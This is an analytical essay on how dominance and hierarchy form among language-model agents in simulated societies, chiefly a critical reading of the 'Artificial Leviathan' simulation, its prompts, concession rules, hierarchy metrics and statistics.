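# How hierarchy and dominance emerge among language-model agents

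## What dominance, status and hierarchy mean among language-model agents

A hierarchy among language-model agents is a lasting pattern in which some members of a group give way and others prevail or command. The agents are computer programs that use a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to decide what to do next. *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated world of nine such agents. Each starts with 10 units of land and 2 units of food, can farm, trade or rob, and owes nothing to the others. Some simulated weeks later, eight of the agents obey the ninth. The designers wrote the rule that makes obedience possible and randomly gave the agents unequal fighting strength, but they did not choose which agent the others would obey.

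What a hierarchy among language-model agents means depends on how the agents work, what kind of rank it involves, and how much of it the designers built in.

### How an agent works

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text, and it keeps nothing from one request to the next. An LLM agent is a language model inside a loop. On each turn a program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a description of the present situation and some record of the past. The model replies with a choice of action. The program then carries out the action, updates the world and adds the event to the record. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, write the choice as

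aₜ ~ π(aₜ | I, oₜ, mₜ)

Here I is the fixed instruction, oₜ is what the agent observes at time t, mₜ is what it retrieves from memory, and π is the model, which gives each possible action a probability. The program draws the action aₜ from those probabilities, so the same agent may act differently in the same situation. The model does not change, so whatever an agent has "learned" about a rival is text in mₜ.

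In *Artificial Leviathan*, an agent's memory is a plain log of the last 30 events the agent took part in. A typical entry records that the agent tried to rob agent 4, that agent 4 resisted, and that the attempt failed and lowered the robber's social position by one unit. An agent's memory depth is the number of past events it can read when it decides. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more elaborate design, a simulated town whose agents also write general reflections on their recent memories every few hours of game time. According to *The Energy Society* (2026), the work of Dai and colleagues shows that a log is enough to produce rich social dynamics in simpler worlds.

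A simulated society adds other agents, whose actions change the situation each agent reads on its next turn. Often the same model runs all of them. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), agents move around a grid that contains a bar. They all start without memories and run on the same model, so any individuality can come only from what each one experiences and records. If ranks appear in such a society, they cannot be explained by high-ranking agents having a more capable model.

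Words such as "rob" and "obey" describe moves in a program. Dai and colleagues decline to infer from their results that agents want or believe things as people do.

### Dominance, status and assigned authority

Dominance is a relation between two individuals. *The centennial of the pecking order* (Strauss, Curley and colleagues, 2022) takes the modern definition from the biologist Drews, in which one member of a pair consistently wins repeated hostile encounters and the other yields by default instead of escalating. A contest is an encounter in which one agent tries to take something and the other resists or gives way. Suppose agent 3 tries to take food from agent 5 ten times, and agent 5 fights the first few times but afterwards hands the food over. Agent 3 now dominates agent 5. A single robbery would not have shown this. Agent 3 may still yield to agent 7, so dominance is not a trait of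 agent 3 itself.

Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, turned the idea into a test that a program can run. Their agents learn by trial and reward and use no language model, but the test carries over. In each encounter both sides choose *hawk* (press the claim) or *dove* (give way). An agent's aggressiveness g towards a particular opponent is the share of their encounters in which it plays hawk. Agent i dominates agent j when

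gᵢ − gⱼ > η

where η is a threshold that the researchers set, 0.55 in their case. If one agent plays hawk 90 per cent of the time and its opponent 20 per cent, the difference is 0.7 and the first dominates. If both play hawk 90 per cent of the time they fight constantly, and neither dominates.

Status is standing based on the respect or competence that others attribute to an agent, which is roughly how Barkett (2026) defines it in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*. It does not require threats. For example, a group of agents dividing up farm work might keep adopting agent 2's plans even though agent 2 cannot punish anyone who ignores them. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a village close to this example and measures an agent's authority after the fact, by how often the others adopt its proposals. Strictly, this measures influence,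 and it is a further inference that the influence comes from respect.

Research on people makes a similar distinction. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* describes Henrich and Gil-White's version, in which a person gains dominance through threat or fear, and prestige through skill or knowledge that leads others to defer willingly. Status among agents is closer to prestige. Power, by one definition quoted in *How to Get the Biggest Slice of the Cake*, is the extent to which an individual controls others' outcomes by granting or withholding valued resources. Power is distinct from status, so an agent that can empty another's food store has power over it whether or not anyone respects its judgement. Power concentration means that a few agents hold a growing share of the resources, decisions or influence.

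Assigned authority is rank that the designer hands out through a role, a title or a special right. Barkett's prompts introduce one copy of a model as "senior expert and team leader" and an identical copy as "junior trainee", though neither has done anything to earn its rank. An experimenter can then observe deference, which means that one agent moves its judgement or action towards another's *because of who that agent is*. An agent that changes its answer because it heard a good argument has not deferred, so the experimenter has to keep the argument fixed and change the title to tell the two apart. Even then the title may be ambiguous, because "senior expert" implies competence and "team leader" implies a right to direct, and deference to an agent with both labels could be a response to either.

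The roles in *Artificial Leviathan* are narrower than any of these concepts, because the program enforces them. All nine agents begin as free agents, which obey no one and command no one. The contest is a robbery, in which the target either resists or concedes. A target that concedes loses the food or land at stake and becomes the robber's subordinate. From then on, it must accept the robber's actions, and the robber, now its superior, owes it protection. An agent becomes the sole ruler when all the others are its subordinates. Dai and colleagues call the resulting state a commonwealth.

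### What "emergent" has to mean

Papers in this field often describe a hierarchy as emergent. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 simulation studies, reserves the word for collective patterns that arise from the agents' interactions and that the experimenter has not encoded. Two of the audit's conditions are directly relevant to rank. The prompt should supply only the essential context and the available actions, with no cues towards a particular behaviour, and the agents should not be able to tell what the experiment is testing. About half of the prompts in the audit failed the first condition because they imposed constraints that determined the outcome in advance.

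For hierarchy, the standard must distinguish the existence of ranks from who holds them. A simulation can provide for ranks without specifying which agents will hold them, just as the rules of a football league provide for a champion without naming the club. In that case the rank order is emergent, although the existence of ranks is not.

*Artificial Leviathan* belongs here. Its rules define what a concession does, and its prompts tell the agents to care about glory and social position. The designers left open who concedes to whom, when, and whether the process ends with one ruler. It is fair to say that a particular ruler emerged, but the agents did not invent subordination. It is also uncertain whether the simulation meets the second condition. It is modelled on the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes's account of the sovereign, and its prompts contain "glory" and "commonwealth",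 both prominent in his political theory. A model whose training text included Hobbes could well associate the prompts with his account.

Of the other two designs, one fixes less in advance than this one and the other fixes more. Ji and colleagues separate the conditions they fix in advance from the patterns they hope to explain, and none of their rules creates a leader or obliges anyone to follow. They do fix kinship, with two clans of six agents each and six agents who belong to neither, so their setup favors influence that follows clan lines. Barkett fixes the rank itself and leaves only the response to it open.

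### From a win-loss table to a hierarchy

Students of animal behaviour have had a century to work out how to record dominance. At the age of ten Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe began to note which of his hens pecked which, and in 1922 he published the result as a "pecking order". The standard record today is a win-loss table. Strauss, DeCasien and colleagues (2022), in *DomArchive*, gathered 436 data sets on 135 species, nearly all of them in this form, with winners in the rows and losers in the columns. An invented table for four agents might look like this:

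| Winner | over A | over B | over C | over D | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 1 | – | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 2 | – | 5 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | – | 0 |

A beat B five times and lost once, so A counts as dominant over B. The last column gives V, the number of other agents each one dominates.

The relations among these four agents form a line, in which each agent dominates everyone below it and no one above it. Real tables are rarely in this order, so they have to be rearranged. *Network Hawkes Process Models for Exploring Latent Hierarchy in Social Animal Interactions* (Ward, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with five animals in which three pairs contradict the original listing, meaning that the lower-listed animal won more often. Reordering the rows and columns leaves one contradiction.

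If A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A, the three form a cycle. Nobody is at the top, and no ranking can fit all three relations. Another possible structure is despotism. *Limited Cognitive Abilities and Dominance Hierarchies* (Huang and Wu, 2022) defines it as one individual dominating all the others, who have no dominance relations among themselves. The term describes only this structure and does not imply cruelty.

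In 1951 Landau proposed a number for how close a group comes to a line:

h = 12 / (n³ − n) × Σ (V − (n − 1)/2)²

The sum runs over all n members of the group. If wins were spread evenly, each member would dominate (n − 1)/2 others. The formula adds up the squared differences from this even share and scales the total so that a perfectly linear hierarchy gives 1. For four agents, the even share is 1.5 and the scaling factor is 12/60, or 0.2. In the table above, V is 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the squared differences are 2.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 2.25. They add up to 5, and h = 0.2 × 5 = 1.

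Now suppose that D had won those three contests against A. V becomes 2, 2, 1 and 1, each squared departure is 0.25, the sum is 1, and h = 0.2. Reversing one pair has taken the group from the top of the scale to the lowest value that four agents can reach when every pair has a winner, because it put A, B and D into a cycle (and A, C and D into another). To reach zero, every agent must dominate the same number of others. Four agents cannot do this because their six pairs do not divide equally among them, but three agents in a cycle each dominate one other. Valente, Deniz and colleagues (2022), who wrote the *socialh* software to compute the index for cattle, treat values above 0.9 as generally a sign of a strongly linear hierarchy.

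In small groups, the index h can be high by chance. If coin flips settled each of the six pairs among four agents, the agents would form a perfect line in 24 of the 64 possible outcomes, more than a third. Among six agents the figure falls to 720 in 32,768, or about 2 per cent. Researchers therefore compare an observed h with the values that chance would produce. *A social Network Analysis of the Operations Research/Industrial Engineering Faculty Hiring Network* (2018) uses a 1995 test of this kind by de Vries, which also allows for pairs with no clear winner. In that study, these are pairs of university departments that have never hired each other's graduates.

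In a despotic group, Landau's index depends heavily on how undecided pairs are counted. The formula assumes that every pair has a winner, so entering V = 3, 0, 0, 0 unaltered gives 1.8, which is above the index's maximum of 1. Crediting each side of an undecided pair with half a win changes the values to 3, 1, 1, 1 and the index to 0.6. A group in which one agent dominates all the others can therefore score well below a group with a clear ranking but small differences between ranks. The index measures linearity, not how much power the top agent has or how reliably it wins. A pair that splits its contests 51 to 49 counts the same as one that splits them 100 to 0.

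Counting wins can mislead in simulations that enforce roles, a problem that doesn't arise with hens. Once an agent in *Artificial Leviathan* has conceded, the program no longer lets it resist its superior, so later wins over it don't show what it would have done without the rule. A fair measure of dominance in that simulation counts wins only up to the concession.

The table also leaves out the order of events, which often explains how a hierarchy formed. In repeated contests, an agent may submit after several defeats. Remembering a win may also make another win more likely, and remembering a loss another loss, which biologists call winner and loser effects. Agents can also defer to titles and credentials without any contest. Among cooperating agents, a few can slowly gain influence as the others keep adopting their proposals.

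## How one contest makes a superior and a subordinate

In *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai and colleagues, first posted June 2024, revised August 2026), one robbery can leave an agent bound to obey another for the rest of the run. The paper includes the text that agents read before and after they submit. Together with the program's rules, this text shows how an attack leads to submission, what duties follow, and how much of the process the language model decided.

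### Why the agents fight

All nine agents run on gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model several generations behind today's. Dai and colleagues chose it over GPT-4 because it answered faster, and they stopped at nine agents because larger groups were impractical to run. Each agent eats one unit of food a day and has one action of its own, which it can use to farm, rob, trade or donate. No agent donated in any trial.

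The harvest from farming is

food = land × u

where u is a random number between 0 and 1 that the program draws afresh each time. An agent with the initial 10 units of land harvests 5 units of food on average, five times what it eats, and only one harvest in ten falls short of a day's ration. Dai and colleagues call the starting position one of scarcity, but an agent that only farmed would usually build up a surplus. Hunger can't explain much of the early fighting.

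The prompt gives the agents other reasons to fight. They read that they enjoy glory, meaning a high social position, which depends on their land, food and number of battles won. They also read that farming does not raise social position (although stored food counts towards it) and that a successful robbery often brings both food and position. Trade is a weaker option because the other agent can refuse, and a refused offer still uses up the day's action. Every agent can see how much food and land the others hold, so a robber can pick a rich target.

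Before a run begins, the program draws three traits for each agent from normal distributions. Aggressiveness has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, covetousness a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 5, and strength a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Aggressiveness and covetousness appear only in the prompt, so they affect the simulation only if they change the model's output.

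The drawn trait values also fit poorly with the scales in the prompt. The prompt gives covetousness a range of 1.1 to 1.6, but with a spread of 5, only about 4 per cent of draws land in that range and about 40 per cent are negative. A covetousness of −4 on a scale that starts at 1.1 gives a model little indication of how to act. This may be one reason Dai and colleagues found only weak correlations between these traits and the agents' behaviour. Strength works differently because the program uses it to settle fights.

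### One robbery, step by step

In an invented example, agent 3 has a strength of 0.9 and agent 5 has a strength of 0.5. On its turn, agent 3 chooses to rob agent 5 and gives a short reason. In one logged case, an agent explained that more land would raise its social position. The attempt uses up agent 3's action for the day, but nothing changes hands yet, because the program holds the robbery as pending until agent 5's turn.

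Agent 5 has to respond before it can take any action of its own. The program sends the model the general description of the world, agent 5's traits and memory, and a separate passage about the robbery. The model must reply with one word, CONCEDE or RESIST, so agent 5 can't bargain, hide its food or call on a neighbour for help.

According to the passage, agent 5 should resist or concede depending on which has the greater utility. The utility of resisting depends on agent 5's desire for glory, given as a number, and its chance of winning. The utility of conceding depends on its desire for peace, also a number, which Dai and colleagues hold constant. But the passage gives no figure for the chance of winning and no formula for combining it with glory. Agent 5 can read its own strength but not agent 3's, so its best evidence about the odds is its record of past fights.

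If agent 5 resists, the program settles the fight with a weighted random draw. The winner rises in social position and the loser falls. If agent 3 wins, it also takes the food or land it came for. If agent 5 wins, it keeps its property, and the defence counts as a battle won. Dai and colleagues write that the loser gives up food or land as well as position, but their sample log of a failed robbery records only the lost position.

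The model then writes a short account of the event, which the program adds to both agents' memories. An ordinary fight changes both agents' social positions and may transfer some goods, but it leaves neither agent owing the other anything. The next time agent 3 attacks, agent 5 will read that it lost last time and may respond differently.

If agent 5 concedes, agent 3 takes the goods without a fight. The program also records a lasting link that makes agent 3 the superior and agent 5 the subordinate.

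Only the target of a robbery can concede. A robber that loses a fight can submit to the winner only if the winner later robs it. An agent that never robs anyone therefore can't gain a subordinate, no matter how strong it is or how many attacks it fights off.

### How much strength decides

The chance that agent A beats agent B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B))

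Two equally strong agents each win half the time. A strength advantage of 0.2 gives the stronger agent a 55 per cent chance of winning, and an advantage of 0.4, the gap between agents 3 and 5, gives it 60 per cent. To win 75 per cent of its fights, an agent would need an advantage of 1.1, more than five times the spread of the distribution.

Gaps that large almost never occur. Two agents drawn at random differ by about 0.23 on average. In a group of nine, the strongest agent typically exceeds the weakest by about 0.6, which gives it a 64 per cent chance of beating the weakest.

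Agents should submit only after repeated losses, so runs of defeats matter more than the odds in a single fight. Agent 5 loses any given three fights in a row with probability 0.599³, or about 21 per cent, compared with 0.401³, or about 6 per cent, for Agent 3, the stronger. A losing streak therefore suggests that an agent is the weaker one, but not reliably.

Suppose the two agents keep fighting until one loses three times in a row and then submits. This simplifies the simulation, which has no fixed number of losses and allows only a target to submit. The stronger agent would end up as the subordinate in 27 per cent of such pairs at a gap of 0.4, and in 38 per cent at a gap of 0.2, which is closer to the average.

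Dai and colleagues deliberately kept differences in strength small because they feared that large ones would let one agent dominate too early and cut the simulation short. This is a reasonable precaution, but it leaves much of the ranking to luck. A superior may have been stronger than its subordinate, or may have won a few nearly even contests at the right time. The agents' own decisions therefore only partly determine their ranks.

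### What a concession creates

After agent 5 concedes to agent 3, its prompts include a new passage that requires it to accept all of agent 3's actions, without limit. Agent 3 may therefore take any amount of agent 5's food or land. Agent 5 may not start any action against agent 3, and it may direct its own actions only at members of its group, meaning agent 3 and the other agents that have conceded to it.

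Under these rules a subordinate cannot rise in rank. It cannot rob a free agent outside the group, and its fellow subordinates cannot submit to it because they have already submitted to agent 3. Its submission is also permanent, since the rules contain no rebellion, expiry date or right to leave.

In return, agent 5 reads that agent 3 will protect it by punishing any outsider who robs it and any group member who cheats it in a trade. Agent 3 reads in a matching passage that it should protect its subordinates because their property is also its own.

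This promise means little under the published rules. None of the four actions punishes or defends anyone, so a superior could retaliate only by using its one daily action to rob the attacker. Subordinates also need no protection against cheating, which cannot happen in the program as Dai and colleagues describe it, because a trade goes through only if it is accepted, and always does then. The protection against robbery could be stronger. An optional line in the general prompt names superiors and independent agents as the ones an agent can rob. If the program enforces that line, outsiders can't rob a subordinate at all, and the rule protects agent 5 whatever agent 3 does.

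Dai and colleagues call each of these links a social contract, but an agent seems to learn most of the terms only after accepting them. They say they warn agents that a concession is permanent, but the robbery passage they print doesn't include this warning. It mentions that the robber will become the superior and the target the subordinate, but not how much the superior may take or what protection the subordinate gets. The prompts that follow the concession list all the terms.

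In trials that restricted the model to its most likely answers, the agents only robbed and resisted. Dai and colleagues suggest that the agents avoided conceding because it implied a lifetime of surveillance and possible punishment. But a target that had never conceded would not have found those consequences in the printed prompts. A simpler explanation is that the robbery passage itself gives the target reasons to resist.

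When an agent concedes, its subordinates also become subordinates of the agent it concedes to. Suppose agents 5 and 8 have both conceded to agent 3, and then agent 7 robs agent 3. If agent 3 concedes, the program makes all three subordinates of agent 7. Agents 5 and 8 have no choice, and may never have had a contest with agent 7. Agent 7 can therefore command them without dominating them in the biologists' sense.

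The transfer also leaves no middle ranks. Agent 3 loses its authority over agents 5 and 8 and becomes one of three subordinates. Each group therefore has one superior and a single layer of subordinates, a structure Huang and Wu call despotism. The agents could not have built a chain of command even if their contests had ranked them in a clear order.

A superior also has a reason to keep attacking outsiders. Under the prompt's rules, robbing a subordinate always succeeds but brings no fame. To gain more fame from fighting, agent 3 has to rob free agents or other superiors, and a superior that concedes brings all its subordinates with it. Enough of these transfers can leave one agent ruling all the others.

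### What the prompt settles in advance

Besides describing the world, the general prompt calls the agents self-centred and instructs them to put their own pleasure and social position first, even at others' expense. It states that "glory is more important than self-preservation", and it tells an agent with less than one unit of food that "your next action will be to rob food". The prompt for choosing a daily action adds that no ethical considerations restrain the agents.

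These lines make conflict likely. The robbery passage then sets out when an agent should submit. An agent that has never lost to this robber "wouldn't want to concede", but one that has lost several times in a row should expect to lose again. Resistance stops being "the correct option" only after many losses to the same opponent.

In this simulation, an agent that resists for a while, loses repeatedly and then submits may be following instructions as well as learning from experience. The prompt includes an instruction to submit after repeated defeats, but it applies only to an agent whose memory contains those defeats.

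It is also a poor lesson given how the program settles fights. Suppose an agent knows nothing about its own strength or its opponent's and has just lost three fights in a row. If it reasoned correctly from the distribution of strengths, it would still expect about a 47 per cent chance of winning the next fight, and about 42 per cent after ten straight losses. Yet the robbery passage states that "if you've lost successively, then you're not likely to win a fight". The agent is only slightly more likely to lose than to win, which is a weak reason to submit permanently.

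The stakes make resisting look even better. An agent that resists wins close to half the time, and when it wins, it keeps its property and gains social position. An agent that concedes always loses what the robber came for and exposes everything else it owns to later seizure. Protection might make up for this if other agents robbed it constantly, but the robbery passage does not mention protection. Conceding here looks more like a response to the prompt's account of what repeated defeat means than a shrewd calculation from the odds.

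The steps of the role change divide up as follows.

| Step | What settles it |
|---|---|
| Whom to rob, and when | The model's choice, although the prompt dictates robbery when food runs short |
| Whether the target resists or concedes | The model's one-word reply, under written advice to resist until it has lost many times |
| Who wins a fight | A random draw, weighted slightly by strength |
| What a concession does | The program, which makes one agent the superior and the other the subordinate |
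| Whether the subordinate obeys | The program, which removes the option to resist |
| How much the superior takes | The superior's model |
| Whether the superior protects | The superior's model, which reads that it should but has no action for doing so |

The model has real freedom at the start of the process and in how a superior uses its position. It has the least freedom when an agent submits, and that step would be the strongest evidence that language-model agents form hierarchies by themselves.

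*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) describes a trade-off between controlling agents through the prompt and leaving them free to act. At one extreme, the prompt prescribes the agents' actions so closely that the simulation becomes a scripted demonstration. *Artificial Leviathan* does not go that far.

The weak effect of the aggressiveness and covetousness scores suggests that the agents do not follow every instruction, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that prompting cannot guarantee how an agent will behave.

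*The PIMMUR Principles* gives a test for distinguishing necessary rules from instructions that steer the result. An instruction steers the result if the simulation would still run without it but the reported behaviour would probably disappear. The sentence that makes a conceding agent a subordinate is necessary by this test, because the program needs some rule about what a concession does. The advice to concede only after many losses is less clearly necessary. The program could still ask for CONCEDE or RESIST without it, and nobody can tell from the text alone whether agents would then submit early, late or never.

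A single instruction of this kind can greatly change a simulation's outcome. The same audit reran a simulation of false news, also on a version of gpt-3.5-turbo, in which the original prompt told agents to favour information that fitted their existing beliefs. With that instruction, an average of 56 per cent of agents ended up believing the false story, compared with 33 per cent without it.

According to *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), few studies test whether a collective outcome survives reasonable changes to prompt wording or memory design. Dai and colleagues did compare several prompt designs, and report that the wording of desires and instructions shaped the agents' decisions. The most informative test of the role change would delete only the advice about when to concede and keep every rule of the program. If agents still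 gave way after repeated defeats, the designers would be less responsible for the pattern.

The loser's submission could still owe something to the model's training. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that it is difficult to separate behaviour that arises between agents from behaviour that a model reproduces from human text. Stories and histories are full of losers who submit to winners, and a model could follow that pattern without any advice in the prompt. Varying the number of times an agent has lost would help to separate the two. An agent that responds to its own record should submit more readily to an opponent that has beaten it five times than to one that has beaten it once, even when the rest of the prompt is identical.

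## How separate submissions end in a single ruler

In *Artificial Leviathan*, an agent that concedes to another becomes its subordinate, and enough concessions leave all the others subordinate to the same agent. Dai and colleagues first ran the simulation four times with identical settings, and all four runs ended with eight agents subordinate to the ninth. In the run they show in detail, this took until day 21. Robberies made up more than 60 per cent of actions early in that run, but robbery became rarer and farming more common as more agents conceded.

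Dai and colleagues treat the agreement between the four runs as a sign that the outcome is reliable. Four runs are weak evidence, since a process that produced a single ruler only half the time would still do so in all four runs 1 time in 16. Their later trials bring the total to 85 runs and make luck a very unlikely explanation. But the rules of the simulation explain the regularity without appeal to what the agents are like.

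### Why the number of independent agents can only fall

An agent is independent if it obeys no one, whether or not it has subordinates. A run starts with nine independent agents and has a sole ruler when only one is left. The table shows how each kind of event changes the number of independent agents.

| Event | Change in the number of independent agents |
|---|---|
| A free agent concedes to another free agent | −1 |
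| A free agent concedes to a superior | −1 |
| A superior concedes to a free agent or to another superior | −1 (its subordinates pass to the new superior) |
| A target resists a robbery, whoever wins | 0 |
| A superior robs its own subordinate | 0 |
| Agents farm or trade | 0 |

The number of independent agents never rises. The published rules leave it unclear whether a subordinate could concede to an outsider, but that would only exchange one superior for another. In a group of nine, eight submissions between independent agents therefore always produce a single ruler, in any order. A group of n agents needs n − 1 submissions.

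The rules also make the outcome certain in the long run, provided that agents keep submitting now and then. Let p be the smallest chance, on any day with at least two independent agents left, that one of them submits to another. If p is above zero, then

expected days until there is a sole ruler ≤ 8 / p

and the probability that a run still has no ruler shrinks towards zero as the days pass. Eight submissions in 21 days correspond to about 0.38 a day. If p were only 0.05, the wait could average up to 160 days, but the end would be the same.

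Agents can end up under a single ruler even if they refuse almost nine demands in ten, because each submission is permanent. Nine agents take 189 actions in 21 days. If 39 per cent of these were robberies, the average across all runs before a ruler emerged, there would be about 74 robberies. Only eight of them, or 11 per cent, would have to end in a binding submission to leave a single ruler.

*Agentic Large Language Models* leaves open how far simulations of this kind are open-ended and how far the prompts and the surrounding program shape them. The count answers that question fairly completely for the existence of a sole ruler in this simulation. The program makes submissions accumulate, while the agents' behaviour determines whether they happen at all, how quickly they come and who is left at the end.

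### How an agent becomes the ruler

In the simulation, followers do not improve an agent's chance of winning a fight. Elsewhere, power often concentrates because early gains make later gains easier, as when a robber baron with many followers can field a bigger army than a lone farmer.

Suppose agent 3 has seven subordinates and agent 7 is the only other independent agent. If they are equally strong, each wins half of their fights, as on the first day. Agent 3 may have more land and food, but neither improves its odds. If agent 3 concedes, agent 7 rules all eight others after receiving a single submission. A sole ruler may therefore have subdued all eight agents itself, or only the last to remain independent.

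The ruler's position is poor evidence of exceptional ability, because the ruler is the one agent that never conceded, and an agent that others rarely robbed would have had few occasions to concede.

Dai and colleagues sometimes speak of chains of concession, but their rules leave no middle ranks, so a run ends with one ruler over eight agents with equal rights. On Landau's index, with undecided pairs counted as half a win for each side, this structure scores

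h = 3 / (n + 1) = 3 / 10 = 0.3

By this measure, the group is far from a linear hierarchy. The score falls as the group grows, to about 0.19 with 15 agents, even though the ruler commands more agents.

### How behaviour changed

Across the 85 runs, Dai and colleagues report large differences between the days before a sole ruler emerged and the days after.

| Share of all actions | Before | After |
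|---|---|---|
| Farming | 0.477 | 0.737 |
| Robbery | 0.391 | 0.037 |
| Resisted robbery | 0.312 | 0.010 |
| Trade offers | 0.132 | 0.228 |
| Accepted trades | 0.044 | 0.068 |

The robbery figure includes resisted robberies, and the figure for trade offers includes accepted trades. Targets resisted about 80 per cent of robberies before there was a ruler and about 27 per cent afterwards, when there were far fewer robberies.

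Farming was the most common action even before there was a ruler. Constant conflict fairly describes the early days of the baseline run, with its robbery share above 60 per cent, but it describes the average run less well.

The trade figures also support a weaker conclusion than the paper's, which is that the final state is one of "flourishing mutual trade". Agents made more offers and completed more trades after there was a ruler, but they accepted 30 per cent of offers, compared with 33 per cent before, so they had not become more willing to accept each other's offers.

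Subordinates must accept every offer from the ruler, so the acceptance rate for offers among themselves may have fallen further than that. If the ruler made one offer in nine, only about 21 per cent of the other offers succeeded. Yet subordinates read that they know everyone in their group well and that the ruler will punish cheats. This should have removed the main reason in the prompt for distrusting a trading partner.

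Some of the 85 runs may not have produced a ruler. Dai and colleagues call them the total dataset, and the number fits four baseline runs plus three runs at each of 27 altered settings. But they also report that some trials with restricted sampling or very short memory never reached a sole ruler, and their correlations with the time taken to reach one cover 83 runs. Most likely, the other two runs never reached a sole ruler, so there was no period under one to measure.

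Leaving out two such runs would lower the later robbery share only slightly, from about 6 to about 4 per cent, even if both had gone on to consist of nothing but robbery. Some experiments also stopped early because the prompt exceeded the model's input limit, and the effect of this is harder to estimate. If the researchers discarded these experiments, the averages cover only runs that stayed within the limit.

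### How much of the peace the rules guarantee

Once there is a sole ruler, two rules directly prevent fights by barring subordinates from resisting the ruler and from starting any action against it. We can estimate how much these rules reduce fighting in a group of nine where every agent robs equally often and picks its targets at random.

The ruler carries out one ninth of the robberies, and no one can resist those. The other eight agents would have aimed one in eight of their robberies at the ruler, but they can no longer attempt these, which removes another ninth of the total. Together the two bans would lower resisted robberies by two ninths, from 0.312 of all actions to 0.243. The actual figure was 0.010, so the bans account for less than a quarter of the fall. If anything, this overstates their effect, because some agents were already subordinates, and unable to resist, before the last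 one conceded.

The remaining fall comes mostly from agents that chose to stop robbing one another, though the prompts encouraged that choice. The ruler gains no fame from robbing a subordinate. Once everyone has the same superior, a subordinate that follows the prompt's optional line about permitted targets has nobody left to rob.

The program cannot have enforced that line in every run. A subordinate can't resist or rob the ruler, so every resisted robbery under a sole ruler must have been between two subordinates. Such fights were rare. At 1 per cent of actions, a group of nine would have one about every 11 days, and any given pair of subordinates would fight less than once in 300 days, which is far too seldom for a ranking to form among the eight.

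The ruler also seems to have robbed less than it could. Unresisted robberies made up 2.7 per cent of actions, and the ruler, as one of nine agents, took about 11 per cent of actions. Even if it committed all of those robberies, it would have robbed on only about one day in four.

Time could also explain part of the change. By day 22 an agent has read about many failed robberies and may have stored enough food that it doesn't need to steal. The prompt also encourages agents to try activities they have neglected. Dai and colleagues compare early days with later ones, so they cannot separate the effect of having a ruler from the effect of more time in the simulation. Separating the two would take a second set of runs with the same fights but no lasting duty to obey.

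### Trials with different settings

Dai and colleagues varied the agents' traits, the size of the group, the length of memory and the randomness of the model's replies. In some of the trials that varied randomness, no ruler emerged.

A setting called top-p limits a model to its more likely continuations of a text. At 1, every continuation remains possible, while at 0.5 the model can choose only from the smallest set of most likely continuations whose probabilities add up to at least half. The agents' top-p averaged 0.5 in one set of trials and about 0.91 in another. An earlier version of the paper calls this setting the agents' intelligence, on the view that the most likely answer is usually the most sensible one. The current version uses a better name, behavioural predictability.

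With top-p at about 0.5, the agents only robbed and resisted, and the setting explains why none submitted. If the model gives the reply RESIST a probability of 89 per cent, an agent sampling without a top-p limit still concedes in 11 per cent of robberies, which is enough to produce a ruler in about three weeks. At a top-p of 0.5, the same agent never concedes, so the number of independent agents stays at nine.

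In these trials, agents could give only their likeliest answer, and they did not start to concede as their losses mounted. This suggests that RESIST remained likelier than CONCEDE even after many defeats, and that many submissions in the baseline runs came from the model's second choice. If so, the single ruler would be due in good part to sampling noise, because the rule of permanent submission turned chance concessions into lasting rank. Dai and colleagues offer another possible explanation, that the trials may have needed to run longer than their resources allowed.

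More randomness caused some agents to reply with actions that did not exist, such as "party" and "inherit". One justified an inheritance by saying it was the same agent as its previous self.

Each submission leaves one fewer independent agent, so a single ruler should emerge at any group size, after 4 submissions among 5 agents and 14 among 15. Trials at these two sizes showed no strong relation between group size and the share of robbing, farming or trading. This evidence is weak, because with three runs at each new size and four at the original one, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

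Changing the agents' traits had little effect. Dai and colleagues varied the average or the spread of aggressiveness, covetousness and strength, and in three further runs drew the traits from a uniform distribution instead of a normal one. Every variation began with conflict, later produced a sole ruler, and became more peaceful under that ruler. When memory depth and group size are counted along with the traits, 62.5 per cent of the correlations between settings and behaviour were smaller than 0.1 before the ruler emerged, and 67.5 per cent were afterwards. Dai and colleagues take these results as evidence that the design is robust.

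Those percentages are close to what chance alone would produce. If each correlation covers all 85 runs and the settings had no effect, about 64 per cent of them would fall between -0.1 and 0.1. The small difference between the two periods also only weakly supports another of the paper's claims, that a ruler makes individual characteristics matter less.

In the paper, this insensitivity is interpreted as a sign that the transition to a single ruler is a robust social process that occurs despite differences in temperament and numbers. Another possibility is that the rules fix the outcome, whatever the agents' temperaments.

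The pattern of exceptions supports the explanation based on the rules. Group size changes how many submissions a ruler needs, and strength changes who wins fights, but neither prevents agents from submitting. The two settings that delayed or prevented a ruler, restricted sampling and very short memory, are the ones that made agents less willing to concede. This is consistent with the count, since the process can fail only if submissions stop. The evidence for robustness is stronger for the fall in robbery, which the bans alone do not guarantee, but nearly all of these trials used the same prompts.

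### How far the result supports Hobbes

Dai and colleagues interpret the sequence through Hobbes's *Leviathan*. Hobbes argued that people without a government live in a "state of nature" with no security against one another. To escape it, they give up their right to act as they see fit and authorise a sovereign with absolute power to keep the peace. Dai and colleagues set three benchmarks based on this argument: conflict at the start, agreements that lead to a commonwealth, and less violence afterwards. All four baseline runs met them.

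*Beyond Static Responses* (2025), a review of simulations with language models, has since adopted this interpretation. It describes the work as closely aligned with Hobbes's original vision, in which rational self-interest leads individuals to form a collective order.

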